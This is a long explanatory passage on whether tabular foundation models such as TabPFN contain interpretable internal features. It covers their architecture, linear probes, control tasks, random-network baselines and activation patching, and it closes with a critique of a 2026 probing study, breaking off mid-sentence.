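# Do Tabular Foundation Models Contain Interpretable Internal Features, and How Can That Be Tested?

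## How a tabular foundation model turns a table into a prediction

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that predicts one column of a table from the others without training on that table. Its developers train it once, on millions of tables, most of them synthetic. A user then supplies a new table in which some rows, the context rows, have a known value in the column to be predicted (the label), and the rest, the query rows, do not. Using the context rows as examples, the network predicts the missing labels in one pass without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

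Tables of this kind underlie credit scoring and clinical risk prediction, where analysts have long used regressions and decision trees. A person can read a regression's coefficients, one per column, or follow a small tree from threshold to threshold. Gradient-boosted trees are harder to read because they add up the outputs of many small trees. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, the company that develops the TabPFN models, foundation models have now replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) make the same observation in *Is One Layer Enough?* and add that the internal mechanisms of these models remain poorly understood.

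Some existing tools help explain a tabular foundation model's predictions without examining its internal computations. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP values to divide TabPFN v2's predictions among the input columns. A SHAP value can show a doctor that age raised a patient's predicted risk, but not what the network computed from age. *TabPFN-2.5* (Prior Labs, 2025) describes software that converts the model's behaviour on one dataset into a tree ensemble or a small network, partly for settings where interpretability requirements or regulation make it hard to adopt a new kind of model. Neither method shows whether the original network contains quantities that a person would recognise. Finding out requires knowing where in the network to look.

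### One table through TabPFN v2

An example table has three columns (age, blood pressure and cholesterol) and a yes-or-no label for heart disease. Four patients with known labels form the context, and a fifth patient is the query row.

The software first turns categories into integers. It then normalises each column by subtracting the mean of the context rows and dividing by their standard deviation. If the four context patients are 40, 40, 60 and 60 years old, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so a query patient's age of 65 enters the network as 1.5.

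A linear map then turns each normalised value into a vector of 192 numbers, called a token, which is the unit a transformer operates on. The label of each context row gets a token too. The query row has no label, so the software fills in a placeholder, such as the average of the known labels (Ye, Liu and Chao, 2025, *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*). The network eventually produces its prediction from this placeholder's token, called the answer token. With N context rows, d columns and k numbers per token, the table becomes a block of (N+1) × (d+1) × k numbers, here 5 × 4 × 192 = 3,840.

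Two columns with the same statistics would be hard to tell apart at this point, so TabPFN v2 draws a random vector for each column, passes it through a learned linear layer and adds the result to every token in that column. Ye and colleagues found that these vectors don't need to mean anything as long as they differ from one another.

The tokens then pass through 12 layers with the same design. Each layer has two attention steps followed by a small feed-forward network. An attention step updates each token using a weighted average of information from other tokens. The network computes a "query" vector q for the receiving token, and a "key" vector k and a "value" vector v for each token it can receive information from. It then averages the value vectors, using weights that sum to one. The weight on token j is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√m), where m is the length of the key vectors. TabPFN v2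 runs six of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

The first attention step works within a row. The query patient's answer token can receive information from that patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and each context patient's label token can receive the same three values for that patient. The second step works within a column, across patients. The answer token can now receive information from the four label tokens, each of which may already carry both a patient's diagnosis and measurements. One layer is therefore enough in principle for a crude comparison between the query patient and the context patients, and later layers can refine it. The two steps have no standard names, and "row-wise attention" can mean mixing across rows or within one row, depending on the paper.

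Hollmann and colleagues restrict the second step so that context rows take information only from context rows, and query rows take information from context rows but not from one another. The activations of the context rows are therefore the same whichever patient is the query. The context rows' tokens could encode a quantity that describes the whole table, such as the slope of the label against age, before the network uses it for any query.

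After each step, the network adds the result to the token's existing vector and rescales the sum. A token's activation at a given layer is the vector it holds after that layer. In the small example, the activations across 12 layers contain 46,080 numbers, and researchers look for internal features by looking for structure in these numbers. Papers number the layers differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) starts from 0, so its layer 9 is the tenth. Ye and colleagues start from 1, so their layer 12 is the last.

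For classification, a small network converts the final activation of the answer token into ten scores, one for each possible class, and then into probabilities. For regression, the output is a probability distribution over narrow intervals of the target's range. TabPFN v2 can therefore assign high probability to values near 2 and near 7 and low probability to the values between them.

The released software is more complicated than this walk-through. By default, one token holds two columns, so a value found in "the token for age" may reflect both age and blood pressure. The software also adds a column that identifies each row, because the network ignores row order and could not otherwise distinguish two identical patients. Hollmann and colleagues describe this identifier as a random number, while *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) describes it as a fingerprint computed by hashing.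 Finally, a default prediction averages four passes for classification or eight for regression, each with the columns shuffled and transformed differently. Because an averaged prediction does not come from a single set of activations, Rezaei Balef and colleagues ran their models with one pass wherever they could.

### Pre-training on synthetic tables

Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN v2 on about 130 million artificial tables, each generated from its own structural causal model. This is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with no loops, in which each variable follows a rule of the form

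zᵢ = fᵢ(parents of zᵢ, εᵢ),

where εᵢ is random noise. To make one table, the generator draws a random graph and assigns functions to its arrows: small neural networks, decision trees, or steps that turn numbers into categories. It feeds noise into the variables without causes and computes the rest in order, once for every row. Then it picks some variables as columns and one as the label, discards the others, and may distort values or delete some of them. The training tables had up to 2,048 context rows and up to 160 columns.

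The network's task was always the same: predict the hidden labels of some rows from the rest of the table. Training minimised the average of −log q(y | x, D), where D is the set of context rows, x the query row, y its true label and q the probability that the network gave to that label. For any fixed x and D, this average is smallest when q equals the true distribution of y across all the artificial tables that could have produced those inputs. That distribution is the Bayesian posterior prediction. *From keypoints to classifications*, a medical application of TabPFN, writes it as

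p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ.

Here φ is a possible mechanism behind the table, p(φ) is how often the generator produces it, and p(D | φ) is how well it fits the context rows. The formula weights each mechanism's prediction by prior frequency and fit.

Suppose only two mechanisms were possible for the heart table. Risk depends on age in the first and on the product of blood pressure and cholesterol in the second. Given the four context patients, suppose the first mechanism has a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. If the query patient's risk is 0.9 under the first and 0.4 under the second, the correct Bayesian prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

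The Bayesian result is correct only relative to the generator, and a real table may come from a process that the generator seldom or never produces. The network also only approximates the integral, because its size and training are finite. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* reports that TabPFN v2 behaves surprisingly poorly, compared with the first TabPFN, on very simple problems with one or two columns.

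A third limit matters more for finding recognisable quantities inside the network: the training loss depends only on the output. A network that returns 0.80 in the heart example has the same loss whether it averages two explicit mechanisms or compares the patient with similar patients. Training on causal models likewise doesn't guarantee that the network reconstructs a causal graph, because no training step requires one as output. Such quantities may help the network predict well, but only experiments on the activations can establish that they are there.

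### How the other models differ

The models in this literature use the same general method but differ in what a token represents. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists the depth and width of several of them. The figure for the TabPFN-2.5 regression model comes from Prior Labs.

| Model | Date | One token represents | Layers | Numbers per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | two columns of one row (default) | 12 | 192 |
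| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | three columns of one row | 24 (18 for regression) | 192 |
| TabICLv2 | 2026 | a whole row | 12 | 512 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | a whole row | 24 | 512 |

For TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 the table counts only the layers that compare rows with one another, after an earlier stage has compressed each row.

TabPFN-2.5 keeps its predecessor's alternating attention and adds 64 "thinking" rows, which are learned during pre-training and don't match any row in the user's table. Prior Labs added them to give the network extra room for computation. A researcher who examines only the tokens of real rows would miss anything the network stores in the thinking rows.

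TabICLv2 first processes each column, then condenses each row into a single vector of 512 numbers, and then compares rows. In those later layers, the heart table has five tokens, one per patient, and no separate tokens for columns such as age or cholesterol. Experiments that inspect or alter a single column's token therefore can't be run directly there.

Mitra, from 2025, keeps a grid of cells, as TabPFN v2 does. Biloš and colleagues describe two differences. Mitra gives each row's label its own slot, and it receives no information about the position of rows or columns, so reordering the columns leaves its predictions exactly unchanged. The difference in labels may be smaller than it sounds, since Ye and colleagues and Hollmann and colleagues both describe a separate label token in TabPFN v2 also. ConTextTab, which researchers have also probed, uses one token per cell.

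In TabPFN-3, Prior Labs dropped the grid used in versions 2 to 2.6. The new model compresses rows as TabICL does, which lets it handle a million rows. It also has a new output stage for classification, but not for regression. The last layer compares the query row's vector with that of every context row, converts the similarities into weights αₙ, and returns the weighted average of the known labels, p = Σ αₙyₙ, averaged over several heads. This final step is by design a vote among context rows, and anyone can list which rows carried weight. However, the weights don't show why the earlier layers made two rows similar.

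Two studies from October 2026 examined TabPFN-3's internals, though neither set out to find named quantities such as coefficients. Gong and colleagues tracked class information through the 24 layers that compare rows, using 272 datasets. On the 72 datasets of one benchmark, a readout fitted separately at each layer reached 82.2% accuracy at the third layer and 85.6% at the last. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced 23 of the 24 layers with a single linear map plus an offset. On the intensive-care records of MIMIC-III, this lowered AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by 0.009. They conclude that TabPFN-3 does its core computation in the stages that encode columns and rows, which Gong and colleagues left out of their layerwise analysis. If that is right, a search for recognisable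 quantities in TabPFN-3 should start in those stages.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5*, dated 14 September 2026, keeps the overall design but doubles the width, handles classification and regression with one set of weights, and encodes each value partly by its rank within its column. Findings about TabPFN v2 therefore concern a model that is several releases old and has a different layout.

### What "human-meaningful" can mean without column names

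The word "feature" has two meanings in this field. In statistics and machine learning, it means a column of the table; Hollmann and colleagues write of "columns, also called features". In interpretability research, it means a quantity or concept that a network encodes in its activations. "Feature attention" in a paper on TabPFN refers to attention among columns, not to concepts inside the network. Using "column" for the input and "internal feature" for the encoded quantity avoids confusion.

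Internal features in a language model can draw on what words mean. Rezaei Balef and colleagues give the example of a model that links "Paris" with "France" although nothing in the prompt connects them. TabPFN v2 cannot use the meaning of column names, because it receives only the numbers in each column. If the heading "age" were changed to "annual income" and the numbers stayed the same, every activation would also stay the same. The model therefore cannot have an internal feature for age as such. Nor can it have one for diabetes as such, though it could encode that certain rows share a pattern of values, which a person who knows the headings could recognise as diabetes.

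The network is left with relations in the data. It could encode that the label rises with the first column, that the product of the second and third columns predicts the label, or that the query row resembles one group of context rows more than another. The published version of *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* reports that the model can infer relations between columns even though the vectors that mark the columns are random.

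Normalisation narrows the candidates further, because the network can encode the normalised coefficient but has no access to the one an analyst would report in a regression table. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.2 points per year of age, and the standard deviations are 10 years for age and 4 points for the score. After normalisation the slope is 0.2 × 10/4 = 0.5. If the hospital had recorded age in months, the original coefficient would be about 0.017, but the network's input and the slope of 0.5 would be the same. Converting between the two coefficients requires the standard deviations of that particular table.

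## How to tell an internal feature from a probe artefact

Suppose TabPFN v2 is run on many tables of ages and risk scores, and some activations track the normalised slope of risk score against age. This could support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the slope is decodable, meaning that a simple model can predict it from the activations, including on held-out data. A stronger claim is that the slope has a shared code, an encoding that stays the same across tables, so one decoder also works on new tables. The strongest is that the network uses the encoded slope to make its predictions. If so, changing the encoded value during a run should move the prediction by the amount the new slope implies. For a query patient whose normalised age is 1.5, raising the encoded slope from 0.5 to 0.8 should raise the predicted normalised risk score by 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45.

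A quantity may be decodable, encoded the same way in every table, or used by the network, and each claim needs its own evidence because none implies the next. A quantity can be decodable without a shared code. If one number in a row's activation equals the product a·b of two columns in one table and −a·b in another, a linear decoder fitted to either table alone would be perfect, but one fitted to both would predict nothing because the opposite signs cancel. A network can also encode a quantity the same way in every table and never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Use doesn't require a shared code either, since later layers could adapt to an encoding that differs from table to table.

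### The linear probe and its score

Researchers usually test decodability with a linear probe. They freeze the network, run it on data for which they have the true value z of some quantity, and record the activation h at a chosen token and layer. The probe predicts

ẑ = w·h + b,

where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is an offset. Training finds the w and b that minimise the sum of (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² over the training examples, often with a penalty on large weights. The usual score, measured on examples left out of training, is

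R² = 1 − Σ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²,

where z̄ is the mean of the true values. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.1, 2.0 and 2.7, the numerator is 0.10, the denominator is 2 and R² is 0.95. Always predicting the mean gives a score of 0, and a probe that does worse than this on new data has a negative score.

R² depends on both the size of the errors and how widely the true values vary. A probe with a typical error of 0.2 scores 0.96 if the slopes have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.36 if their standard deviation is 0.25. Because the experimenter chooses that spread, scores from different experiments aren't directly comparable.

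A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, may score higher, but it may also do the computation itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Belinkov (2021) asks in *Probing Classifiers* whether a score of 87.8 would be high or low. Answering that requires a comparison, and different comparisons rule out different rival explanations for the score.

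### Memorisation and control tasks

A probe may be accurate because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang tested for this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

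Their linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate, but memorisation could account for much more of the nonlinear probe's result. (Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, use "selectivity" for something else: how far a single neuron's association with one concept outweighs its associations with others.)

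For numerical quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a simple version of the control. It shuffles the target values at random, retrains the probe ten times, and reports 1 − (error on the real task / mean error on the shuffled task). In experiments on tables, however, shuffling values across all rows also breaks the link between values and the tables they came from, which a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a better control. It gives all of a language model's activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising where an activation came from.

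The equivalent for tables is to assign each table a random number and train the probe to predict that number instead of the table's true slope. If the probe predicts the random numbers on new rows from the same tables as well as it predicts the slopes, it may only be recognising tables. For a quantity that varies by row, such as a·b, the experimenter can shuffle the true values within each table. Shuffling preserves each table's average, so the probe's score on the shuffled values shows how much of its original score comes from telling tables apart.

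Control tasks can mislead because they rely on the assumption that activations contain no information about randomly assigned labels. When activations clearly identify each word, its random label is easy to learn, so a high control score can reflect informative activations as well as a powerful probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although the other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

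### What the raw inputs already reveal

A second rival explanation is that the quantity was already easy to predict from the raw inputs. Training the same probe on those inputs tests this. For example, if a and b are independent and each has mean zero, the best linear prediction of a·b is a constant, and R² is 0. If they are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the linear formula 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25 predicts the product with an R² of 6/7 (about 0.86). Normalising the columns makes no difference, because a linear probe can undo it. An R² of 0.90 from a probe on the activations would therefore be impressive for the mean-zero inputs but nearly worthless for the inputs between 0 and 1.

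Regression coefficients have a similar problem. For x-values with mean zero, the least-squares slope is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². If an experimenter reuses the same x-values in every table, the slope is a fixed weighted sum of the labels, and a linear probe can compute it from the raw labels without the network. Drawing new x-values for each table prevents this.

### A random layer that multiplies

Even when a linear probe fails on the raw inputs and succeeds on the activations, the network need not have learned to compute the quantity. The reason is an identity from school algebra:

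a·b = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4.

The product ab equals ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4. For a = 3 and b = 2, this is (25 − 1)/4 = 6. If a layer has one unit that returns (a + b)² and another that returns (a − b)², a linear probe can therefore decode the product just by giving them weights of 1/4 and −1/4.

Nobody has to choose these two sums carefully. Take three units with arbitrary weights that return (2a + b)², (a + 3b)² and (a − b)². Each is a different mixture of a², a·b and b², so a weighted sum can cancel the squares and leave the product:

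a·b = (8(2a + b)² + 3(a + 3b)² − 35(a − b)²) / 120.

With a = 3 and b = 2 this is (512 + 243 − 35)/120 = 6. Almost any three randomly drawn units would work, with different probe weights. Real networks rarely use squares, but a weighted sum of enough random units with another curved response can approximate a square over a limited range. The random layer provides enough curved functions of its inputs for the probe to combine into the product, even though the layer has learned nothing about multiplication.

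The appropriate comparison is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, analysed in the same way as the trained one. Hewitt and Liang made this comparison using a linear probe that predicted parts of speech. The probe was 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that processed ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second trained layer, so accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from training. However, selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words. The comparison with random weights therefore works best alongside a control task.

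*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons more generally. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to emotional photographs in a dead salmon. The article's demonstration uses 300 film reviews and a language model with random weights. Several directions in the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe beat a trivial baseline. Some of these results come from testing many candidates without correction. TabPFN v2 has 12 × 192 = 2,304 numbers per token across its layers, so testing each at the 5% level would flag about 115 by chance. A statistical correction removes these false positives, but not effects that are large relative to chance and equally large in a random network. The article also suggests finer comparisons, such as randomising a single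 block or using a partly trained network.

### Decoys and held-out tables

A trained network might also mix its columns indiscriminately, making many products decodable whether the task needs them or not. If the label depends on a·b, an experimenter can check for this by also training a probe to predict a decoy such as a·c, which has the same form but no role in the task. Equal scores would mean that the decodability of a·b has no special connection with the label. Belinkov describes a language study in which Ravichander and colleagues applied the same principle. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property.

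A probe can recover a quantity that the network never computed as a separate step, even when a decoy fails. Suppose the label is z = a·b + c, and a layer linearly encodes both c and the network's answer, which is close to z. A probe can then recover a·b almost perfectly by subtracting c from the answer, while the decoy a·c fails. But the network may have reached z without computing a·b separately, for example by comparing the query row with similar context rows. A score for a·b is more informative at layers where z isn't yet decodable.

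The choice of test data matters just as much for quantities that belong to a whole table, such as its slope. With 100 tables of 50 rows each, holding out ten rows per table leaves every slope in the probe's training data. A linear probe on 192 numbers has more weights than there are tables. If each table leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, the probe can match each trace to an arbitrary value and still score well on the held-out rows. Holding out whole tables rules out this explanation, and it is the minimum test of whether the model encodes slope in the same way across tables. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) put many pairs of coefficients into one large table, with an extra column to switch between them. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, they concede that their successful probes likely relied on signatures of the individual datasets.

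If the slopes take only a few values, new tables will repeat values from the training tables, and a probe could sort tables into known groups. A stricter test therefore also holds out a range of slopes, for example by training the probe on slopes below 1 and above 2 and testing it on slopes between 1 and 2.

One control is seldom enough, as the random layer shows. A probe can decode a·b from this layer but not from the raw inputs, and the same probe weights work on new tables and new values because the algebraic identity holds for every a and b. The probe could also do badly on a control task with random targets. All three results would suggest a learned feature, and only the untrained-network and decoy controls would show that nothing had been learned.

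### Changing the activations

A probe doesn't change the network's computation, so it can't show that the network uses a feature. To test this, researchers alter activations during a run and measure the effect on the prediction.

Ablation removes or neutralises a component. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the average output over a dataset. Researchers can also remove only the direction that a probe has found, by replacing h with

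h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

After this step w·h̃ is 0 for every example, so the probe can no longer distinguish them. Belinkov reports that Elazar and colleagues did this repeatedly in a language model, fitting a new probe after each removal. Removing a property with a high probe score did not always reduce performance much, which is direct evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can decode.

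Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as running a model on one input, saving some of its activations, and inserting them into a run on another input. With the heart table, the clean run might use the query patient's real age and the corrupted run a different age, with everything else the same. Components that respond to the patient's blood pressure then drop out of the comparison. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) scores the result as

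restoration = (ŷ_patched − ŷ_corrupted) / (ŷ_clean − ŷ_corrupted).

If the clean prediction is 0.80 and the corrupted one is 0.30, the gap between them is 0.50. Copying one clean activation into the corrupted run might raise its prediction to 0.70, which recovers 0.40 of that gap and gives a restoration score of 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Barez and colleagues warn that the score becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted predictions are close together, and that it can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

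The scores of separate components need not add up to 1, so a score can't be read as a component's share of the effect. Suppose a network computes a·b, with a = 3 and b = 2 in the clean run and both equal to 1 in the corrupted run, so the outputs are 6 and 1. Restoring a alone gives 3, a score of (3 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.4, and restoring b alone gives 2, a score of 0.2. The remaining 0.4 is recovered only when both are restored together.

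The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that feed a third. If the third needs both, restoring only one does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting either one breaks it. If the third needs only one of them, restoring either one restores the behaviour, and corrupting only one has no effect. A component can therefore be necessary without being sufficient, and an experiment in one direction shows only part of how the components work together.

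A high restoration score can also be uninformative. Biloš and colleagues shuffled the labels given to TabPFN v2, which reduced its mean accuracy on ten datasets from 0.874 to 0.497. Patching in clean activations at the first, sixth or tenth block restored it to 0.874. This is expected if the patch covers everything a block passes on, because all later layers then receive the same input as in the clean run. The result confirms that the intervention works but doesn't narrow down where the network stores information.

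Interventions can also mislead by creating activations that never occur naturally. TabPFN v2 rescales each token's vector after every step, so an all-zero activation would not normally arise. A bad prediction after zero ablation may therefore reflect the strange input to later layers rather than the loss of a particular quantity. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for such experiments, describes zero ablation as outside the normal range by construction. Copying activations from another real run usually causes less disruption, but it can still create combinations that no real table would produce.

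A small ablation effect doesn't prove that a component was unimportant, because later layers may compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on language models in which backup components replaced about 70% of a removed component's effect. At that rate, ablating a component that contributed 10 points to an output would lower the output by only about 3.

Patching a single direction within an activation can also make a network appear to use a quantity that it ignores, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks the quantity of interest, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the output but is 0 in normal runs. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). Patching only along the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns the corrupted activation into (0, 1). The output changes because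 the second number is now 1, a value it never takes in normal runs. Patching the whole activation would expose the mistake, because the output would not change.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to conclude from a low probe score that a property is not represented, since the probe may be too weak. Belinkov quotes several studies that drew this conclusion. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on grammatical links between words, the probe closest to a linear one reached 89.0% accuracy, and a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. They take the difference as a sign that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, although the flexible probes' low selectivity makes the gain hard to interpret.

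A probe can miss a quantity in more ways in a tabular model. It may read the answer token when the slope is stored in the context rows' tokens, or the tokens of real rows when TabPFN-2.5 has stored the slope in its thinking rows. It may be trained to predict the slope in the original units when the network represents only the normalised slope. Its training data may pool tables for which the network encodes the slope differently, as in the example with opposite signs. It may also have too little data. With thousands of numbers per activation and only a few hundred tables, a probe can fit its training set in many ways without finding the one that generalises. A negative result is convincing only if the same probe can find a comparable quantity known to be present, such as the value of an input column.

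### Why tabular models are good test cases

Some of these difficulties are easier to handle in tabular models than in language models. To test whether a network encodes a coefficient, an experimenter can set that coefficient exactly, which isn't possible with the sentiment of a film review. The experimenter can also make columns independent to prevent accidental correlations, and construct a decoy with the same distribution as the real quantity. However, Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the kind of inputs tested, so an experiment on z = a·b + c doesn't establish what the network does with hospital records.

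The experiments also take little compute. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* uses tables of 1,000 rows by default, and Biloš and colleagues repeated their patching experiment with five random seeds on each of the ten datasets. Researchers can therefore run untrained copies, repeat control tasks and test on hundreds of held-out tables.

For some simple tasks, the experimenter can even calculate the optimal answer. Suppose labels follow y = βx plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², and the slopes β themselves come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The best estimate of the slope from the context rows is then

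β̂ = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + σ²/τ²).

If the true slope is 0.5, Σxᵢyᵢ is 2.4, Σxᵢ² is 4 and σ²/τ² is 1, the least-squares slope is 0.6 and the optimal estimate is 0.48. The network never receives the true slope, so a probe for it would have some error even if the network were ideal. A researcher can calculate the size of this unavoidable error and test whether the activations track the optimal estimate more closely than the least-squares slope.

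## Coefficients and intermediate products in TabPFN v2

In January 2026, Gupta and colleagues published what they believe is the first study of TabPFN's internal computations. They built synthetic tables from simple formulas, so they knew every coefficient and intermediate step, and trained probes to recover these values from TabPFN v2's activations. They conclude that the model holds coefficients and intermediate products in a linearly decodable form, and that it works through a formula in the order a person would.

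They ran the following tests, with layers numbered as in their paper:

| Quantity | Table | Activations used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and β | many separate tables, z = αx + βy | all rows of a table | poor accuracy, even in training |
| α and β | one merged table with a switch column | one row, without the switch token | high R²; sharp rise at layer 6 |
| a·b | z = a·b + c | one row | high R²; sharp rise at layer 6 |
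| a, b, c and a·b | z = a·b + c | answer token only | very high R² from layer 5 |
| z | z = αx + βy and z = a·b + c | answer token only | very high R² from layer 5 |
| z, read by the model's own output stage | z = αx + βy | answer token only | close to the true answer around layer 8 |

None of these experiments changed the activations, so they test whether TabPFN v2 encodes the quantities, not whether it uses them. Gupta and colleagues leave patching, ablation and steering to future work. They also note that their formulas are much simpler than the noisy relationships in real tables.

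### Two ways to look for coefficients

The coefficient experiments used the formula z = αx + βy, where x and y are columns and z is the label. Gupta and colleagues first generated many tables, each with its own α and β, and ran TabPFN v2 on each table separately. For each table, they joined the activations of all rows at a given layer into one vector, then trained a probe to predict α and β from these vectors. The probe performed poorly even on the tables it was trained on. They inferred that TabPFN v2 encodes the coefficients differently each time it receives a new table as context.

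They then merged the tables into one and added a column u, whose value determines which pair of coefficients applies to a row. If u = 1 stands for (2, 1) and u = 2 for (−1, 3), a row with x = 1 and y = 2 has the label 4 when u is 1 and the label 5 when u is 2. The probe now received the activations of a single row, without the token for u, and had to predict that row's coefficients. It scored well on both training rows and held-out rows. R² rose sharply at layer 6 and fell at the last layer.

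Because the probe failed across separate tables, Gupta and colleagues think the successful one "likely" distinguished signatures of the individual datasets instead of decoding the coefficients. They conclude that TabPFN v2 has no universal encoding of coefficients, although some information about them can be extracted within one fit. Their introduction is less careful and describes the coefficients as explicitly represented during the computation.

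### How a probe can memorise the switch settings

The concession matters more than its place in the paper suggests, because a linear probe can memorise surprisingly many switch settings. Gupta and colleagues don't calculate how many, but the limit can be calculated from the size of the activations.

Take a network with only two activations per row, and suppose that every row with u = 1 has the activation (0, 0), every row with u = 2 has (1, 0), and every row with u = 3 has (0, 1). These signatures identify the setting and contain nothing about its coefficients. If the values of α for the three settings are 7, −2 and 5, the probe

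α̂ = 7 − 9h₁ − 2h₂

gets all three right. Any other three values would work just as well with different weights. The probe has two weights and an offset, which is enough to match three arbitrary numbers. Only with a fourth setting would it lose this freedom. If the rows with u = 4 had the activation (1, 1), the probe would have to predict −4 for them, whatever their true α.

In TabPFN v2, each token has 192 activations, so the tokens for x and y together have 384. A linear probe on them has 384 weights and an offset, so it can assign any values to as many as 385 settings, provided that no signature is a weighted average of the others (with weights that sum to one and may be negative). If the probe also receives the answer token, it has 576 activations and can fit up to 577 settings under the same condition.

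The real limit is somewhat lower because rows with the same setting have different x and y, so their activations differ, and the probe's output must not depend on those differences. Each direction along which x and y change the activation uses up one of the probe's weights. With 50 such directions, the probe can still memorise 335 settings exactly, and more than that approximately.

It would be hard to exceed this limit in a single table. Hollmann and colleagues recommend TabPFN v2 for tables of up to 10,000 rows. Dividing 10,000 context rows among 385 settings leaves fewer than 26 rows for each setting, and the model has to infer each setting's pair of coefficients from those rows alone.

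Testing on new rows doesn't help, because a new row with u = 2 has the same signature as old rows with u = 2. The finding by Gupta and colleagues that the encoding generalises within a fit therefore covers only new rows of familiar settings.

Leaving out the switch's token doesn't remove the signature either. TabPFN v2 can't predict z without knowing u, so information about u has to reach the answer token, and attention within the row can also carry it to the tokens for x and y. The separation may be even weaker because each token holds two columns by default, so u may have shared a token with x or y unless the experimenters changed this setting.

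The sharp rise at layer 6 counts against the simplest version of the signature explanation, in which the tokens contain only the number u. A linear probe would do badly on such tokens, because α is 5, −1 and 4 at u = 1, 2 and 3, and the best straight line through these points has an R² of only 0.02. The rise therefore suggests that TabPFN v2 processes the switch value in its middle layers. It may be calculating coefficients, but it may also be spreading u over many activations so that rows with different settings become easy to tell apart. Separating the rows this way would help prediction, since the model should draw on context rows with the same u when it predicts a query row.

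Holding out coefficient pairs would decide between these possibilities. The merged table would stay the same, with context rows for all of its settings, but the probe would be trained on query rows from only some of them. With 50 pairs, it could be trained on 40 and tested on the other 10. If the probe had memorised signatures, its R² on the 10 new pairs should fall to around zero or below, whereas a probe that had found a common encoding of α should keep most of its score. The experimenter would also have to assign the switch values at random, because if α increased steadily with u, a probe that read only u could pass this test by interpolation.

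### Why the probe on separate tables may have failed

Gupta and colleagues treat the failed probe as evidence that the encoding differs between fits. Their probe's setup suggests several other explanations, which they don't discuss. The calculations below are not from their paper.

The probe's poor training accuracy is odd. With 100 rows and two tokens per row, the long vector for one table has 100 × 2 × 192 = 38,400 numbers, and each table supplies only one training example. A linear probe with 38,401 free parameters and, say, 1,000 training tables can normally fit any targets exactly, including random ones, so it should have had excellent training accuracy and poor accuracy on new tables. Poor training accuracy points to a strong penalty on the weights, an optimiser that stopped too early, or tables that were indistinguishable to the network. None of these would show that TabPFN v2 encodes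 coefficients differently in each fit.

Even with better training, the long vector is a bad input for this purpose. Each weight of the probe belongs to a fixed position, such as the 17th row, but the 17th row of one table has nothing to do with the 17th row of another. A formula with one column, zᵢ = αxᵢ, shows what can go wrong. Anyone can calculate α from one row, by dividing z₁ by x₁. Yet if the experimenter draws new x-values with mean zero for every table, the covariance between α and any single label is

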